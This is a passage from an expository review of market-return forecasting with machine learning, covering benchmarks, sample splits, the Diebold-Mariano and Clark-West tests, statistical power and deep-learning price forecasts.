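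#### The timing strategy

The timing result is separate evidence because it doesn't depend on the choice of benchmark. Gu and colleagues use Campbell and Thompson's trading rule, with the same limits on short selling and borrowing. The three-layer network's strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.77, compared with 0.51 for holding the index. By Campbell and Thompson's formula, an R² of 1.80% implies a Sharpe ratio of about 0.70, so the two results are roughly consistent.

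Some of the gain probably comes from the trading rule. The newsletter Systematically Biased gives the usual formula for the position as the forecast divided by the product of the investor's risk aversion and the recent variance of returns. With this formula, a forecaster who always expects the same return still cuts the position when the market becomes volatile. This may be why the regression on three characteristics gained 0.07 although its R² was negative. If so, about a quarter of the network's gain of 0.26 requires no forecasting skill.

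Chance is harder to rule out. If the strategy's returns had a correlation of 0.8 with the index, the difference between two Sharpe ratios measured over thirty years would have a standard error of about 0.12. The gain of 0.26 would then be just over two standard errors, and it is the largest among twelve models. But this network also had the highest R² for individual stocks, and all five networks gained between 0.19 and 0.26, so choosing the best model afterwards explains only part of the gain. However, the five networks make similar forecasts, so luck that helped one would tend to help the others.

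Gu and colleagues ran the same tests on 29 other portfolios, and the three-layer network had a positive R² for every one. But 24 of them only buy stocks and so move with the index, which makes their results weak confirmation. The other five are long-short portfolios, and timing them changed the Sharpe ratio by between −0.04 and 0.15. No model clearly improved on holding the momentum portfolio.

#### A second bottom-up test

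Vitor Azevedo, Christoph Riedersberger and Mihail Velikov tested the approach on later data. According to CXO Advisory's *Bottom-up ERP Estimation by Deep Learning* (2025), they gave neural networks 290 firm characteristics, 14 economic variables and 49 industry indicators. They refitted the networks every year on all earlier data, chose the settings on the latest six years and averaged the forecasts of networks of different sizes. The data start in 1957 and the forecasts in 2000. They used only characteristics that researchers had already published, which should remove much of the hindsight that Li and colleagues found in stock-level studies.

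The forecasts had a monthly R² of 2.74%, a figure Azevedo (2026) also reports in the talk abstract *The Aggregated Equity Risk Premium*. Alpha Architect's *The Aggregated Equity Risk Premium* reports that a strategy that followed the sign of the forecast returned about 768% from 2000 to 2021 after trading costs (about 10.3% a year), compared with 376% for the market (about 7.4% a year).

The abstract does not name the benchmark. Over 22 years, an R² of this size has a standard error of about two percentage points. A strategy that follows the sign of the forecast holds the market when the forecast is positive, so its gains over the market had to come from months with negative forecasts. But Campbell and Thompson's results improved when they ruled out negative forecasts. The sample also includes the crashes of 2000–2002 and 2008, and avoiding much of either would have been enough to beat the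 market by a wide margin.

### What pooled models miss

A pooled model, trained on all stocks and months together, estimates the average return that went with each characteristic over the training period. Jagannathan, Liao and Neuhierl, in *Robust Stock Index Return Predictions Using Deep Learning*, argue that this is the wrong quantity for forecasting an index. They assume that a few common factors drive stock returns and that other factors, which drive book-to-market ratios, predict those return factors a month ahead. Under these assumptions, they prove that a pooled network's index forecast approaches the return expected given the firms' characteristics. The forecast misses the part of the expected return that arises when the book-to-market factors are above or below the level those characteristics imply, and this part may account for most of the movement in the expected market return.

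The proof covers models that use only firm characteristics. Gu and colleagues' networks also use the market's book-to-market ratio and seven other economic variables, which should restore some of the missing part.

Fitting a separate network to each month's stocks doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the market rose 5% last month, a network trained only on that month learns to predict returns of about 5%, and more for stocks with high betas. Given today's characteristics, it forecasts about 5% again. Jagannathan and colleagues show that such a network recovers last month's actual factor return, which contains little information about the next month's.

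Their own method uses the monthly networks only to build a better predictor:

1. Each month, a neural network relates stock returns to 87 firm characteristics. Its fitted values estimate expected returns, with most of the noise in single stocks removed.
2. From the fitted values of neighbouring months, they extract each stock's exposure to the common factor.
3. They average the stocks' book-to-market ratios, using these exposures as weights instead of company size.
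4. They regress the market's return on the previous month's average over the last 60 months and use the result to forecast the next month.

Steps 1 to 3 become more accurate as the number of stocks grows, even over a short period, and the weights can change as companies do. Step 4 is an ordinary market regression with only 60 observations. By the earlier rule, estimating a constant and a slope from 60 months adds forecast error equal to about 3.3% of the return variance, compared with about 0.2% for a historical average of several hundred months. The predictor would need a true R² above 3% to make up for this, which seems unlikely unless the weighting makes it much better than the usual book-to-market ratio.

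The proof that the method beats a pooled model also requires the link between the book-to-market factor and later returns to be stable or change slowly. Jagannathan and colleagues accept that this may be true only some of the time, so they calculate a standard error for each forecast. They then combine their method with a pooled model, giving their own forecast less weight when its standard error is large.

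### Characteristics averaged over the market

Another way to use stock-level information is to average a characteristic over all companies without ranking it first. Engelberg, McLean and colleagues (2023) did this in *Do Cross-Sectional Predictors Contain Systematic Information?* for 140 characteristics that published studies had found to separate high-return stocks from low-return ones. Earlier researchers had already turned 26 of them into market predictors. Engelberg and colleagues computed an equal-weighted and a value-weighted average of each of the 140 characteristics, which gave 280 predictors, 253 of them usable.

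At the 10% level, 27 of the 253 predictors were significant in forecasting the next month's market return within the sample, and 43 in forecasting the next year's. About 25 would pass at that level by chance even if none worked. Engelberg and colleagues therefore adjusted for the number of tests with a resampling method, which estimates how good the best results would look if no predictor worked, while allowing for correlation among the predictors. After the adjustment, no predictor was significant at horizons of one or three months. At one year, two were significant at the 5% level: asset turnover, which compares a company's sales with its assets, and the Z-score, a measure of bankruptcy risk.

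Out-of-sample, 3% of the predictors were significant at one month and 17% at one year, but none remained significant after the adjustment. Asset turnover had an out-of-sample R² of 17% at one year, which is not significant for the best of 253 attempts. The 26 characteristics from the market-forecasting literature did better in-sample than groups chosen for theoretical reasons, such as valuation ratios, as one would expect if journals had selected the successes. None of the 26 was significant out-of-sample at one month.

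Engelberg and colleagues conclude that these characteristics do not generally help predict the market as a whole. Their evidence is strong only against large effects. A predictor with a true monthly R² of 0.5% would have an expected t-statistic of only about 1.6 after 500 months, far too low to be significant after adjusting for 253 tests.

### Anomaly returns as market predictors

Dong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Anomalies and the Expected Market Return*, used last month's returns on 100 long-short portfolios as predictors, each portfolio built from a published anomaly, instead of the characteristics behind them. As Systematically Biased describes the study, the data run from 1970 to 2017, with the first ten years used for the initial fit and an expanding window after that. An ordinary regression on all 100 returns forecast very poorly. Several more constrained methods, including a regression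 on the average of the 100 returns, had R² values near 2% or even 3% against the historical average.

The result is surprising because a long-short portfolio is supposed to cancel the market's movement. Dong and colleagues attribute it to mispricing. Short selling is costly and risky, so overpricing corrects slowly, starting with the most overpriced stocks and spreading to the rest of the market. Falling prices among the stocks that anomalies mark as overpriced would then be an early sign of a weaker market.

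This sign can be easier to see in the long-short return than in the return on the overpriced stocks alone. Suppose a market-wide shock with a standard deviation of 4.8% hits both sides of the portfolio, and a correction with a standard deviation of 1% hits only the short side. The correction is only about 4% of the short side's variance, but subtracting one side's return from the other's removes the market shock and leaves the correction.

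The slope from regressing next month's market return on the long-short return can be written as

β(long-short) = β(short) × Var(S) / Var(L − S) × (C_L − C_S) / C_S

L and S are the returns on the long and short sides, and C_L and C_S are their covariances with next month's market return. The first factor measures how strongly the short side predicts the market. The second measures how much noise is removed by subtracting S from L, and the third measures how much of the signal this cancels. If both sides predict the market equally well, C_L equals C_S and the slope is zero. The explanation therefore works only if overpricing lasts longer than underpricing.

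#### The replication

Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2024), in *Do Anomalies Really Predict Market Returns?*, repeated the exercise with up to 153 anomalies in 42 countries, using data from 1990 to 2021 on more than 80,000 stocks. The R² values were typically negative, and the timing strategies brought no reliable gain. This is weaker evidence than one might expect from 42 countries, because national markets move together and each has barely three decades of monthly returns, part of which goes into fitting the models. With 240 months of data, a weak but real predictor would also have a negative expected R².

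The US tests are more damaging. Cakici and colleagues compared four collections of anomalies, and according to Systematically Biased, only the original one predicted the market. The other three come from widely used research libraries and aim to capture the same kinds of mispricing, so they should predict the market too if slow correction of overpricing drives the result.

Cakici and colleagues also drew random sets of 100 anomalies and varied how they built the portfolios. The R² changed a lot between draws, and few designs came close to the original results. The predictive power in the original set was concentrated in anomalies related to share issuance. Welch and Goyal's one significant annual success also came from issuance and depended on the oil shock. Systematically Biased, an independent study using another public collection, also found that the average anomaly return had almost no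 predictive power, and that the little it had appeared only under particular choices, such as an expanding window.

#### The reply with pooled countries

In *Anomalies and Links to Market*, Dong, Li and colleagues respond with data from 44 countries outside the United States. They agree that the evidence is weak country by country. Only about 17% of the anomalies are significant at the 10% level in the average country, and the best R² for the six largest developed markets outside the US is 1.40%, under a single method. But when they combine the countries into one large market, weighted by stock market size, and combine the anomaly returns the same way, all six of their forecasting methods have a significant R², between 0.91% and 6.92%.

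Pooling could help because, as they argue, it averages out national noise and gives more weight to large markets. But the upper end of the range, a monthly R² of 6.92%, is hard to believe because it would raise an investor's Sharpe ratio from the S&P 500's 0.51 to about 1.08.

Countries that score high on all three factors in the slope formula have an R² of 6.47% when combined, compared with −0.44% for those that score low on all three. One of the factors is how strongly the short side's return predicts the market, so the sorting partly selects countries where the prediction works. The contrast is convincing only if the sorts use data from before the forecasts.

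The long-short return predicts the market much less well in emerging markets than in developed ones, but the long and short returns each predict it in emerging markets when used alone, with an R² of 3.60% or more. Dong and colleagues attribute this to slow correction of both overpricing and underpricing there, so subtracting one return from the other cancels the signal. The explanation fits their formula, but a researcher who can choose among long, short and long-short returns has three chances to find a predictor in each group of countries.

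The link between anomaly returns and the market may be more reliable over very short periods. Aleti, Bollerslev and Siggaard (2025), in *Intraday Market Return Predictability Culled from the Factor Zoo*, report strong evidence that recent returns on many long-short portfolios predict the market's movement within the same day. One possible reason is that news reaches some groups of stocks before others. This delay could last minutes or hours and leave nothing to predict a month ahead.

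### Samuelson's dictum

The economist Paul Samuelson held that investors price single stocks more efficiently than they price the market as a whole. If so, the market should offer larger pricing errors to exploit, but the record of machine learning suggests the opposite. Dong and colleagues cite Samuelson's view as a reason to expect stronger mispricing in their pooled market than in single countries.

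Large pricing errors may last longer in the market as a whole than in individual stocks because they are riskier to trade against. An investor who thinks one oil company is too expensive can sell it short and buy a similar one, so that changes in the oil price and the market largely cancel. An investor who thinks all shares are too expensive has nothing comparable to buy, and selling the market short means bearing its full risk, perhaps for years.

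In Gu and colleagues' results, R² is higher for the index (1.80%) than for individual stocks (0.40%) largely because the index contains less noise, so the difference is not strong evidence for the dictum. The two percentages are shares of very different variances. Using the standard deviations above, 0.40% of a stock's variance is about 0.9 squared percentage points, while 1.80% of the market's is about 0.4.

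The dictum is about the size of pricing errors, but the accuracy of a monthly forecast also depends on how quickly investors correct them. Suppose the market's price typically differs from its true value by 20%, and 1/120 of the gap closes each month. The predictable part of the monthly return then has a standard deviation of about 0.17%, compared with 4.78% for the return itself, which gives an R² of 0.12%. With thirty years of data, error in estimating the slope lowers the expected R² of the forecasts by 0.28 percentage points, so even a forecaster with the right predictor should expect to do worse than the historical average.

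Now suppose a single stock is typically mispriced by only 10%, but a tenth of the gap closes each month. The predictable part of its monthly return then has a standard deviation of 1%. If the whole return has a standard deviation of 15%, the R² is 0.44%, about what the best neural networks achieve. Thousands of stocks have such errors each month, so a model has many examples to learn from and an investor can spread money across them. The market as a whole corrects so slowly that thirty years contain only about three separate episodes.

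## How benchmark, window and test change the verdict

Two researchers can fit the same model to the same returns and disagree about whether it works. They may compare it with different simple forecasts, start the test period in different years, choose the model's settings by different rules or use different statistical tests. Because the signal in stock returns is weak, any one of these choices can turn an apparent success into a failure.

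### The benchmark

The three-characteristic regression of Gu and colleagues has a monthly R² of 0.16% for individual stocks when measured against a forecast of zero, and 3.74% when measured against each stock's historical average. These figures imply that the historical average's summed squared errors are about 3.7% larger than a zero forecast's. That ratio is enough to roughly convert other forecasts' R² from one benchmark to the other.

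| Forecast for individual stocks | R² against zero, % | R² against the historical average, % |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for every stock | 0.00 | 3.59 |
| Regression on all 920 inputs | −3.46 | 0.25 |
| Regression on three characteristics | 0.16 | 3.74 |
| Network, three layers | 0.40 | 3.97 |

Forecasting zero for every stock takes no skill, yet it would have an R² of 3.59% against the historical average. The regression on all 920 inputs does much worse than a forecast of zero, but it would slightly beat the historical average. This weak benchmark also hides the differences between models. The network's R² is two and a half times that of the three-characteristic regression when the benchmark is zero, but only 6% higher when it is the historical average.

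For the market, a long historical average is the harder benchmark to beat. Gu and colleagues do not name the benchmark behind their S&P 500 scores, so the scores are difficult to interpret.

### Start dates and estimation windows

Every out-of-sample test needs a start date for its forecasts, and there is no accepted rule for choosing it. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated how often a researcher who chooses the date after seeing the results would find false predictability. Suppose the model has one extra parameter and its predictor is useless, and the researcher tries every start date between 10% and 90% of the way through the data and reports the best result. A test that should find false predictability 5% of the time then finds it 15% of the time. Searching only between 80% and 90% still gives a rate above 10%. To bring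 the rate back to 5%, the researcher would have to require significance at the 1% level or stricter. The problem is worse for models with more parameters.

The bias can also arise when each researcher tries only one date, because earlier studies that tried others may have influenced the choice. False successes are most common with late start dates, which leave few forecasts to judge, while real predictability is more likely to look strongest with an early start date. A significant result over a short recent period is therefore more suspect than an equally significant one over a long period. Tests of language models often have to use a short period, because the model's training text may already describe earlier returns.

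The performance of very large models can depend heavily on the period studied. Guo and colleagues found that these models beat the market before 1975 and did much worse afterwards.

The estimation window is a separate choice. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, forecast the S&P 500's monthly excess return from 1964 to 2004, comparing a regression on the dividend-price ratio with a model that had only a constant. They also forecast quarterly US output growth from 1985 to 2004, comparing a benchmark that used only the previous quarter's growth with a model that added an index of economic activity. They ran each comparison with both a rolling and an expanding window. The R² values below are calculated from their average squared errors.

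| Forecast | Window | Benchmark's squared error | Larger model's squared error | R², % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock returns | Last 120 months | 18.92 | 19.57 | −3.4 |
| Stock returns | All past data | 18.91 | 19.14 | −1.2 |
| Output growth | Last 67 quarters | 3.89 | 3.93 | −1.0 |
| Output growth | All past data | 3.80 | 3.67 | 3.4 |

For output growth, which model wins depends on the window. For stock returns, the dividend-price regression loses with either window, but the rolling window nearly triples the loss. The window hardly affects the constant, because a constant is much easier to estimate than a slope on a predictor that drifts for years.

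Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, argue that researchers who try many windows and report the best will find predictability too often, while those who try only one may miss predictability that exists in only part of the sample. Their examples come from exchange rates, where the windows in published studies on monthly data range from 93 to 216 months. They propose computing the test for every window from 15% to 85% of the sample, then comparing either the largest value or the average with a critical value that allows for the search. In their application, the evidence for predictability became much stronger, even after allowing for the search.

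### Tuning with and without hindsight

Researchers also have to choose settings such as the strength of a ridge penalty. Running the whole test under many penalties and reporting the best result uses the test data for tuning, even if every coefficient is estimated from earlier data. With 120-month windows, for example, the very large model's alpha was significant with almost no penalty but fell just short of significance when Guo and colleagues chose the penalty each month from past data.

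The best settings can also change as data accumulate. Gu and colleagues re-tuned their models every year. In the first ten test years, their elastic net typically kept fewer than five of the 920 inputs, but after 2000 it kept between 20 and 40. Partial least squares produced no reliable index for much of the early period and later used three to six. Choosing these settings once, using the whole sample, would probably have given the 1987 models more inputs than the data available then could support.

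A rough calculation shows how hard it is to tune a market forecast using only the data available at the time. If the earlier predictor has a true monthly R² of 0.3% and its slope is estimated from 240 months, multiplying that slope by about 0.42 gives the best forecast, with an expected out-of-sample R² of 0.13%. Calculating that fraction requires the true R², so a forecaster with 12 years of validation data has to infer the fraction from 144 returns. In a sample that size, the measured gain over the historical average has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, more than four times the gain itself. The shrunken slope would beat a slope of zero in the validation data fewer than six times out of ten.

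Guo and colleagues prove that cross-validation finds the best penalty, but only in large samples, so their proof helps little with forecasting the market. Stock-level models have far more data to tune on, which helps explain why Gu and colleagues lost so little performance when they used past data to choose the model each year.

### Testing whether a forecast was more accurate

A positive R² can be luck, so researchers test whether it differs reliably from zero. The standard starting point is the test that Diebold and Mariano (1991), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, proposed for any two competing forecasts. For each month, the researcher computes the benchmark's squared error minus the model's:

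dₜ = (rₜ − bₜ)² − (rₜ − fₜ)²

These are the same monthly differences that Welch and Goyal add up in their running score. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

DM = average of dₜ / (standard deviation of dₜ / √n)

where n is the number of forecasts. If the differences are correlated over time, as they are with overlapping annual returns, the standard error has to allow for that. The test needs few assumptions. The errors can be non-normal and correlated with each other, and a researcher can replace squared errors with another measure of loss, such as absolute errors.

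The earlier forecaster has a true R² of 0.5% and no estimation error. Its monthly advantage has a standard deviation of about 14% of the return variance. After 360 months, the standard error of its average advantage is about 0.75% of the return variance, so the expected test statistic is only 0.7.

### When the benchmark is part of the model

The Diebold-Mariano test can wrongly favor the simpler model when the other model contains it. A regression on the dividend-price ratio becomes the historical average if its slope is zero, so statisticians call the two models nested. If the ratio has no predictive power, the two models are the same in principle, but error in estimating the slope usually gives the regression the larger squared error. The Diebold-Mariano statistic therefore tends to be negative.

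Clark and West measured this in simulations. With a useless but persistent predictor and 120 months of data, the regression's average squared error exceeded the benchmark's by 0.24. That is about 1.3% of the return variance of 18, somewhat more than the 1/t rule of thumb suggests. The ordinary test should have found false predictability 10% of the time, but in the median of 48 simulated settings it did so 0.8% of the time. A test that finds false predictability so rarely will also miss much of the real predictability.

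Their solution is to estimate the cost of the noise and add it back. The noise makes the model's forecast differ from the benchmark's, so they use the squared gap between the two forecasts:

cₜ = (rₜ − bₜ)² − [(rₜ − fₜ)² − (bₜ − fₜ)²]

The researcher averages cₜ and divides the average by its standard error. If the result is above 1.645, the researcher concludes that the predictor has some value, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. In the simulations, the adjusted test falsely indicated predictability 8% of the time at a nominal level of 10%, much closer to the target than the unadjusted test.

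In the earlier made-up month, the historical average was 0.6%, the model forecast 0.9% and the market returned −2.0%. The squared errors were 6.76 for the historical average and 8.41 for the model, so dₜ is −1.65. Adding the squared gap between the forecasts, 0.09, gives a cₜ of −1.56.

Multiplying out the squares gives a simpler expression:

cₜ = 2 × (rₜ − bₜ) × (fₜ − bₜ)

The adjusted difference is positive whenever the model's forecast and the actual return fall on the same side of the benchmark forecast. It equals twice the profit of an investor whose position is the model's forecast minus the benchmark's, and who earns the market's return minus the benchmark forecast on each unit of that position. If the benchmark forecast is zero, the investor's position is the model's forecast, and the Clark-West statistic equals the strategy's annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number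 of years.

The test can reject "no predictability" even when R² is negative. In the earlier example, the market's expected return is +1% in half of all months and −1% in the other half, and the forecaster always knows the sign but may get the size wrong. The table gives the expected statistics for this example after 360 months, with a benchmark forecast of zero.

| Forecast | R², % | Diebold-Mariano statistic | Clark-West statistic |
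|---|---|---|---|
| ±1% (correct) | 3.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| ±2% | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |
| ±4% | −30.8 | −3.8 | 3.8 |

In the last row, the forecasts are significantly less accurate than zero and also contain significant information about returns.

The Diebold-Mariano test checks whether the forecasts, with all their estimation error, were more accurate than the benchmark, which is what an investor who has to use them as they are needs to know. The Clark-West test checks whether the predictor would improve the forecast if its true coefficient were known, which matters to an economist studying whether expected returns vary. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) note that Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White developed methods for cases where estimation error does not shrink to zero, for example with a rolling window, so there is also a proper test of the forecasts as an investor would use them.

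In one of Clark and West's own examples, the larger model forecast output growth slightly worse than the benchmark with the rolling window (an R² of −1.0%), yet the adjusted statistic was 2.07, which is significant. For stock returns, the adjusted statistic was 1.17 with all past data and 0.04 with the rolling window. The 1.17 is below the usual 10% threshold of 1.282 but above a more exact threshold for that design. Clark and West call this "some statistical evidence" against the hypothesis that returns are unpredictable.

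Readers can easily take too much from a significant Clark-West statistic. For a correctly specified regression, the average of cₜ, as a share of the return variance, is about twice the true R² however badly the estimated forecasts did, so it is not an estimate of R². The theory covers linear models fitted by least squares, and Clark and West warn that some of it may not extend to nonlinear ones. Systematically Biased describes the test as the usual choice in studies of market forecasts, including those that use penalised regressions. For neural networks and trees, the statistic is still a useful measure of trading profit, but the exact critical values are less certain.

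### How much data a test needs

Even the right test has little chance of detecting a small signal. When a researcher regresses next month's return on one predictor, the expected t-statistic is roughly

t ≈ √(n × R² / (1 − R²))

where n is the number of months. For a true R² of 0.5%, reaching 1.96 takes 1.96² × 0.995 / 0.005, or about 764 months, which is 64 years. Even then, about half of all samples would give a lower figure. An 80% chance of a significant result would take about 130 years.

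Out-of-sample tests need more years of data. The table shows about how many years of forecasts it takes for the expected statistic to reach 1.96. The third column assumes the forecaster knows the true coefficient. The last assumes the forecaster estimates it each month from the past 20 years, which are not included in the count.

| True monthly R², % | Regression on all the data | Diebold-Mariano, coefficient known | Clark-West, 20-year window |
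|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 128 | 512 | 341 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 256 | 117 |
| 1 | 32 | 127 | 45 |
| 2 | 16 | 63 | 19 |

An R² of 0.5% is worth having, based on the earlier Sharpe ratio calculation, but no out-of-sample test on thirty years of market returns can reliably detect it.

Clark and West's simulations are consistent with this. With 120 months of data for each fit and 360 forecasts, the adjusted test detected a genuine predictor only 19% of the time at the 10% level, and the ordinary test 3% of the time. Clark and West say this predictor has an R² of about 5%, but the parameters they print imply about 0.17%, which fits the low detection rates much better.

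Stock-level tests have an advantage here because a long-short portfolio spreads its money over hundreds of stocks. By the same relationship between Sharpe ratios and t-statistics, a portfolio with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1.35 has an expected t-statistic of about 7 after thirty years, and a portfolio with a ratio of 0.6 has about 3.3. This is the main reason researchers argue about whether the market is predictable at all, while their arguments about single stocks are mostly about costs, small firms and recent years.

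### The defence of in-sample evidence

Some econometricians consider a failed out-of-sample test weak evidence against predictability. Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian argued in 2004 that splitting the sample loses information, so an out-of-sample test can miss a relationship that a test on all the data would detect. They also argued that out-of-sample tests do not automatically protect against data mining, because a researcher can search for models that do well out of sample just as easily as for models that fit the whole sample.

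Cochrane made a related argument about stocks in *The Dog That Did Not Bark* (2008). If dividend yields vary, they must forecast dividend growth or returns. They do not forecast dividend growth, and Cochrane treats this as stronger evidence for predictable returns than the return regressions themselves. Cochrane also simulated histories in which returns were predictable and found that a poor out-of-sample R² was common. Cochrane therefore reads Welch and Goyal's results as a warning about using the regressions in real time, not as evidence that expected returns are constant.

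Hansen and Timmermann (2013), in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, give the argument a precise form. For a regression with one predictor, an expanding window and errors of constant variance, they show that in large samples

T ≈ (t for all the data)² − (t for the initial data)² + log ρ

T is the sum of the monthly differences dₜ divided by the error variance, so dividing T by the number of forecasts gives approximately the out-of-sample R². ρ is the share of the data in the initial period, before the first forecast, and each t is the ordinary t-statistic of the predictor's slope. The formula subtracts any evidence from the initial period.

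Suppose there are 720 months of data and forecasts begin halfway through. Two predictors each have a t-statistic of 0.5 in one half of the data and 3.0 in the other, so each has a t-statistic of about 2.5 over the whole period.

| Predictor | t, first half | t, second half | T | Out-of-sample R², % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger late | 0.5 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Stronger early | 3.0 | 0.5 | −3.6 | −1.0 |

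The two predictors have the same evidence over the full sample, but in a different order. If the true relationship never changes, that order is a matter of chance, and the second predictor does worse in the out-of-sample test only because of bad luck. Starting the forecasts later weakens the test further. Hansen and Timmermann calculate that a test whose forecasts begin three-quarters of the way through the data needs a sample 73% larger to be as powerful as one whose forecasts begin a quarter of the way through. Diebold, who co-invented the Diebold-Mariano test, concluded in a blog post that out-of-sample comparison in such settings loses power and "delivers no extra benefit".

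The argument is sound if the relationship is stable, but the evidence on market predictors puts that in doubt. If investors learn about a predictor and trade on it until it stops working, or if the economy changes, the second predictor in the table is one that used to work. An investor would want to know that, and the average over the whole sample hides it. Welch and Goyal also found that many predictors did badly after 1975 even with coefficients fitted to all the years. The lower power of out-of-sample tests cannot explain that result.

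Selection also inflates the full-sample t-statistics of published predictors. Data from after publication avoid this bias, provided later researchers do not pick among many predictors again. The most useful part of the retest by Goyal, Welch and Zafirov is therefore the handful of years after each original sample, although those years are too few to establish whether any one variable predicts returns. Together, these arguments suggest that the negative results show only that investors could not have relied on the usual regressions. Returns may still have a small predictable component that no available sample could confirm.

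### Many predictors, one history

The usual t-statistic threshold of 1.96 is meant for a single test. If a researcher tests 46 independent, useless predictors at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is about 91%. The Bonferroni correction, which Gu and colleagues also use, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 46 predictors, that raises the one-sided threshold from 1.645 to about 3.07. A regression on a predictor with a true monthly R² of 0.5% needs about 156 years of data for its expected t-statistic to reach 3.07.

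The Bonferroni correction is too strict when the predictors resemble one another, as valuation ratios do, because ten similar tests raise the risk of a false positive by less than ten independent ones. The alternative is a resampling test like the one Engelberg and colleagues used. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) cite White and Peter Hansen for tests of whether the best single model beats the benchmark, and Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf for tests that identify a group of models that do. Hubrich and West, in *Forecast Evaluation of Small Nested Model Sets*, adapt the Clark-West adjustment to a small number of models tested together. One of their two procedures compares the largest adjusted t-statistic with a threshold that accounts for having picked the largest.

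None of these methods can account for tests that nobody reported. A study may correct for its own twelve models, but the choice of those twelve reflects decades of research on the same US returns. This problem is smaller with data from other countries or later years, although national markets move together and there are few later years to test.

### Many ways to run one test

Researchers testing the same idea can also reach different results because they set up the test differently. To forecast the market from anomaly returns, they must choose which anomalies to include, how to weight the stocks in each portfolio, how to treat extreme values, where to draw the line between high and low stocks, and whether the estimation window rolls or expands. Systematically Biased lists more choices in turning a market forecast into a trading strategy. Some studies replace negative forecasts with zero.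 Some keep the position between 0 and 150% of wealth, while others allow short positions of up to 100%. Most set the investor's risk aversion to 3 and estimate the variance from a rolling window, which Dong and colleagues set at 60 months. All nine choices are defensible, and with only two options for each, there are 512 versions of the test.

In the replication of Dong and colleagues' study, only one of four anomaly collections predicted the market, which shows how much these choices can change a result. The choice of method can also change the sign of a result within a single study. Gu and colleagues' models all use the same stocks and test years, but their monthly R² for the S&P 500 ranges from −1.55% for a regression on a few combined inputs (principal components) to 1.80% for the three-layer network.

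Two recent studies measure how much design choices change the results. In 2024, Minghui Chen, Matthias Hanauer and Tobias Kalsbach fitted more than a thousand machine learning models to stock returns, varying the algorithm, the return being forecast, the inputs and the training method. The monthly return gap between the top and bottom groups of stocks ranged from 0.13% to 1.98%. The variation due to design choices was 59% larger than the standard error, which is the uncertainty a single study usually reports. *Forking paths in financial economics* found that, for equity premium prediction, each additional design choice widened the average range of t-statistics by at least 30%. At that rate, five extra choices would make the range nearly four times as wide.

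All the gaps in the 2024 study are positive, which supports the view that machine learning can rank stocks, but their wide spread leaves the size of the gain very uncertain. For the market, the typical range across reasonable designs includes zero. Unless researchers also report the designs that failed, a single positive result may reflect the design as much as the market.

### What a credible test reports

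- The R² against the hardest simple benchmark, which is a long historical average for the market and usually zero for single stocks, with the benchmark's window.
- Results for every start date and estimation window that the researchers tried, or a plot of the running score.
- The rule for choosing each setting, and the data available to that rule on each forecast date.
- Both the Diebold-Mariano and the Clark-West results, where the benchmark is part of the model, and a standard error for the R².
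- The number of predictors, models and designs that the researchers tried, with a significance threshold that allows for them.
- The smallest true R² that the test would have detected most of the time.
- The returns from trading on the forecasts, after costs, and how they changed over the test period.

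## Deep learning, language models and live contests against the random walk

Many deep-learning studies forecast the next day's price instead of the next month's return. Their forecasts often have a correlation above 0.99 with actual prices, while monthly return forecasts have R² values below 1%. The high correlations come almost entirely from how the studies measure accuracy, and the forecasts are usually no better than repeating yesterday's price.

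### Scoring forecasts of price levels

An R² on price levels normally compares the model with the average price over the whole test period:

R² = 1 − Σ(pₜ − fₜ)² / Σ(pₜ − p̄)²

Here pₜ is the logarithm of the price on day t, fₜ is the forecast made the day before, and p̄ is the average of pₜ over the test period. Suppose log prices have a standard deviation of 15% around that average and move by about 1% a day. A forecaster who repeats yesterday's price then scores 1 − 0.01²/0.15², or 0.9956. The score is high because the benchmark is an average over several years, which is a poor forecast of the next day's price. A model with squared errors twice as large would still score 0.991.

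This R² also barely rises when a model has real skill. A model that explained 0.5% of the variance of daily returns would have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.1 from timing alone, before trading costs, but its R² on price levels would be 0.99558, compared with 0.99556 for a forecast that repeats yesterday's price.

Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, compared such models with yesterday's price. They forecast the closing level of the S&P 500 one day ahead from nine inputs, including the latest close, the unemployment rate and indicators of recent price trends. They used linear regressions, LSTM networks and simpler recurrent networks (RNNs), which process the last five days in order. They fitted the models on data from 2006 to 2021 and tested them on 966 trading days up to July 2025. They trained each network 30 times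 from different random starting values and averaged the errors.

The table shows one leading version of each model type. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. The last column uses these errors to compare each model with a forecast that repeats yesterday's price.

| Forecast | Typical error, index points | Correlation with actual prices | R² against yesterday's price, % |
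|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's price | 53.16 | 0.9973 | 0 |
| Lasso regression | 54.63 | 0.9971 | −5.6 |
| LSTM, one layer | 54.06 | 0.9972 | −3.4 |
| LSTM, two layers | 54.41 | 0.9971 | −4.8 |
| RNN, one layer | 56.27 | 0.9970 | −12.0 |
| RNN, three layers | 53.97 | 0.9972 | −3.1 |

No model beat yesterday's price on average, even though Sitaula and Opitz chose these versions after seeing the test results, which favours the models. The correlations are nearly identical, so they don't show this difference. When Sitaula and Opitz averaged the forecasts of ten networks, the result was still slightly worse than yesterday's price, but not significantly (p = 0.18 for the LSTM and 0.25 for the RNN). In effect, the networks had learned to repeat the last price with a little noise.

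Sitaula and Opitz explain how similar networks can appear to beat the random walk by 30–40%. Some researchers smooth the price series before scoring the forecasts. This removes part of each day's unpredictable movement and lowers the measured error by 10 to 20 points, but nobody can trade at a smoothed price. Some report only the best of many training runs. Among the 180 runs of one-layer RNNs, the best had an error of 52.99, just below the random walk's, although the average for every network size was above 56. If a study also leaves out the no-change forecast, readers cannot notice the problem. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that these practices together can turn an error of about 55 points into a reported 34.

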